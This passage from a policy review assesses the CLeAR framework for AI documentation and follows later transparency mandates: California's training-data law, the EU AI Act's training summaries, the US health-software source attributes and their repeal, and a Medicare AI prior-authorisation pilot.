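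Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues drew these conclusions from publications and did not interview organizations that had rejected the tools. Their review is therefore better evidence of what designers overlook than of why adoption is low. But the faults they identify match the obstacles in Winecoff and Bogen's review, which includes studies of practitioners at work.

CLeAR does little about the disagreement over value. Chmielinski and colleagues name several purposes for documentation and want someone to check that it helps readers, but they suggest no way to measure success. Winecoff and Bogen list the evaluation of CLeAR itself as "None". Chmielinski and colleagues give stronger advice on context, asking teams to consider their audience and consult experts and affected communities. Each team still has to adapt the framework, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues criticize other general-purpose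 frameworks for passing on this burden.

Labour is a more serious gap. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that organizations are less likely to recognize or pay for documentation work that is easy to miss. For example, datasheets include a question about how much the people who collected the data earned, so a data scientist may have to get records from another department. Other forms include questions about whether data could offend or harm people, which many engineers have no training to judge. Automation can save time, but someone still has to check the output.

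Chmielinski and colleagues recognize that documentation takes time and skill, and they want organizations to provide resources, reward the work and secure support from executives. Yet their five steps are for practitioners, who usually can't set budgets or decide promotions, and "be realistic" largely means working within whatever resources they have. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues call for institutional solutions instead of individual ones. For example, managers could give each document an owner, include the hours in the project plan, count the work in performance reviews and delay a release until its documentation is ready, though CLeAR doesn't assign any of these duties.

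The advice on integration has a similar weakness. Chmielinski and colleagues recommend building documentation into existing tools, and the evidence on separate tools supports them, but they give no example of an organization that has used CLeAR to do this. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues quote the hope that CLeAR will be "a realistic guide" as an example of leaving integration to the future. That criticism is a little harsh, given the recommendation about existing tools.

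Winecoff and Bogen found that organizations typically prioritize documentation only when regulations require it or clients ask for it. If they are right, the CLeAR report's call for mandatory documentation could have more effect than its advice to practitioners.

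## What the authors asked of policymakers, and what has happened since

Chmielinski and colleagues want documentation to be mandatory because they see it as a way to hold organizations accountable for their AI systems. It helps most when an internal reviewer or outside auditor has to examine it. If the documentation is missing or misleading, or reveals a fault in the system, the organization can then hand some decisions back to people or take the system offline until someone fixes it. Without this review and response, documentation may change nothing, so they call it "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability.

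"The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency" makes three other recommendations to policymakers. Rules should be specific to each area, since documenting a cancer detector requires different information from documenting a spam filter. Regulators should decide what developers must disclose and what they may redact. Regulation should take account of how developers built a system as well as the finished product.

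The report leaves legislators to decide who should review the documents, what the penalties should be and whether anyone should be exempt. Taken literally, a rule covering the creation of every dataset would apply to a student's spreadsheet as well as to a hospital's patient records. A workable law would need some threshold, or a very short form for low-risk cases.

### The laws and codes the report cited

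In 2024 Chmielinski and colleagues saw signs of a move toward requiring documentation. They cited a May 2023 US Senate hearing, where several speakers called for "fact sheets" or "nutrition labels" for AI, and a series of laws, bills and codes. These measures have since had mixed outcomes.

| Measure | What has happened |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
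| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended |
| 2023 US executive order on AI | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| White House AI Bill of Rights | Never binding; the Biden administration, which wrote it, left office in January 2025 |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (G7 countries) | Voluntary; the OECD began collecting companies' reports under it in 2025 |
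| Singapore's guidelines on personal data in AI | Final version published in March 2024; advisory only |
| Brazil's AI bill | The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house |

The EU AI Act is the most useful of these for judging what mandatory documentation achieves, because it is binding and has produced some documents. A California law on training data and a US federal rule on health software are also useful, though neither is on the list.

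### Summaries of training data

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. The categories include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted, private or synthetic (machine-made) material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

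The early summaries are vague. Orr cites OpenAI's summary, which lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A novelist who reads it can't tell whether OpenAI trained a model on her books.

Such a summary is Legible by CLeAR's standards but barely Actionable. The twelve categories should make it Comparable, but answers this general would fit most large language models, so a reader learns little from comparing two summaries. The law better meets the Robust principle, because developers must publish documentation again when they release a substantially modified system.

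Developers also have a reason to stay vague about their training data. Copyright holders have sued several of them, and specific disclosures could help the plaintiffs. A law that requires only a high-level summary doesn't solve this problem, since a company can comply while disclosing very little.

Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and Orr reported in late October that the company was appealing.

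CLeAR treats data sources as basic facts but lets developers redact trade secrets, so it gives some support to both sides. Detailed answers with marked redactions would be a reasonable compromise and would give readers more information than a high-level summary.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has a similar aim. It requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The EU's AI Office published a six-page template in July 2025. In it, providers separately describe public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data,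 then explain how they respect limits on data mining and remove illegal content. The design is promising by CLeAR's standards because it has a common format and an identifiable audience.

Compliance was poor at first. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and by 12 January 2026 had found only five. None came from a major provider, although many of them had released updated models since the template appeared. The duty had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The January count is therefore good evidence that companies neglect the duty when there is no penalty, but much weaker evidence of what they do once there is one. Orr, writing almost three months after enforcement began, still described early compliance with the California and EU rules as broad and vague.

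To judge the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 separate checks. They grouped these under six qualities:

- clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, which together measure transparency
- accessibility and comprehension, which together measure usefulness

Each part of the template gets its own score, so a reader who cares only about scraped websites can look at the 46 checks on that part. This is far more specific than CLeAR's four definitions. But the six qualities don't include being up to date, even though four of the seven earlier studies behind the scheme included it. Outsiders also can't compare the summary with the training data, so correctness is hard for them to judge, and a provider that filled in every field neatly but wrongly might still score well.

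### The US health-software label

A federal rule on health software required much more detail. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

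Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, its performance, and the plans for maintaining it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link.

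As written, this rule satisfies all four CLeAR principles better than either training-data law. Every vendor covers the same 31 items, in language that users should understand. The items include unsuitable uses of the tool, which are directly relevant to deciding whether to adopt it. Developers also had to review and update the information regularly. In a February 2026 letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that the attributes "function like a nutrition label".

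The letter was a response to ONC's December 2025 proposal to abolish the source attributes, made before the requirement had been in force for a full year. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. In the final version, known as HTI-5, ONC removed only 14 criteria, but it still dropped the source attributes and the related duty on developers to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

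ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, presents the changes in general as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. Nonalgorithmic summarizes the agency's specific reasons for removing the attributes:

- clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients
- the cost of compliance discouraged investment
- the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination

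The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That figure covers the whole rule, including the other criteria it removes or revises, so it does not measure what the source attributes cost.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. A hospital's AI committee could ask for the evidence behind a sepsis alert before the hospital switched it on, and later compare the alert's results with the vendor's claims. A clinician on a night shift has little time to read about training data and usually can't choose a different product.

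That reply is persuasive about who could use the information, but Nonalgorithmic gives no figures on how many committees did use it. ONC's reason is weaker, because it concerns only clinicians and the requirement was very new. ONC had also promoted the label to clinicians before it counted their lack of interest against it. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to ask their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

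CLeAR's advice to start from the audience would have helped here, because the hospital's buyers and its clinicians depended on the same list. ONC could have required a full document for the buyers and a few lines for the clinicians, perhaps listing only the patients for whom the alert is unreliable.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital systems can probably insist on this more easily than small ones. If each hospital negotiates its own list, the documents will become less Comparable. The FDA will only partly make up for the missing information, because many of these predictive tools fall outside its review of medical devices.

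### Why a required label can still fail

A label protects people only if someone reads it, understands it and can act on it. Food labels work under unusually good conditions, because a shopper who dislikes the ingredients can buy something else. A patient can't choose which sepsis alert the hospital uses. If the novelist learned that OpenAI had trained a model on her books, she would still have to negotiate or sue. Legislators can require a label without giving its readers any power to act on it, and may then feel they have dealt with the problem.

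Orr makes a related criticism of dataset disclosures. A list of what a dataset contains does not explain why the developer included it or how anyone could object. Developers also tend to write the documentation afterwards, when improvised decisions can look like an orderly plan. Readers then can't see where the developer might have chosen differently. Orr borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's term "transparency theater" for disclosures that amount to a show of compliance.

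CLeAR answers the point about reasons fairly well. Chmielinski and colleagues want developers to document early and to record why they wanted the dataset, how they decided what to collect and remove, and which communities they involved. Such records could be useful for web crawlers, the programs that gather pages for training. Orr cites research finding that a crawler's rules for choosing pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. If a developer recorded those rules and the reasons for them, speakers of other languages would have something specific to challenge.

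However, CLeAR allows broad redaction, which might let a company withhold its crawling rules. The recommendation is right, but neither the California law nor the EU template, as Orr and Blankvoort and colleagues describe them, requires developers to follow it.

CLeAR concedes that documentation is not enough, but it has no real answer to the problem of power. A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows what else accountability can require. In six US states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and approvals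 rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

No document written before launch could have contained those results. The public learned of them because officials checked the vendors and kept records, and because an outside group sued to get the records. A label can't replace that checking, but a good one would still have helped, since it could have stated the expected error rate and disclosed that the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

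### Who has taken up the framework

CLeAR has had no visible influence on these mandates. ONC published the source-attribute rule in January 2024, four months before the CLeAR report came out. The EU template came later, but its sections are organized by type of data source, not by CLeAR's four principles. No law, finished standard or controlled trial appears to have used the framework. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting a standard for documenting datasets and models, which could eventually supply the common structure that the Comparable principle calls for.

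Microsoft and NISO, a US organization that sets information standards, posted notices about the report, but posting a notice does not commit anyone to using its principles. The speaker at the 2025 webinar did apply them, but that speaker was one of the framework's lead authors.

Researchers mostly treat CLeAR as one proposal among many, as the two literature reviews did. TechOps, a set of documentation templates for the EU AI Act, also cites the report. None of this shows that any team has written better documents because of the framework.

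Blankvoort and colleagues needed a set of criteria for judging AI documentation, which is what CLeAR is about. They took their six qualities from seven studies of technical documentation and data quality, most of them about software. Clarity and comprehension are close to CLeAR's Legible principle, and consistency is close to Comparable, so the principles seem sound enough. But the assessors also needed questions they could answer about a particular document, and they had to write all 242 themselves.
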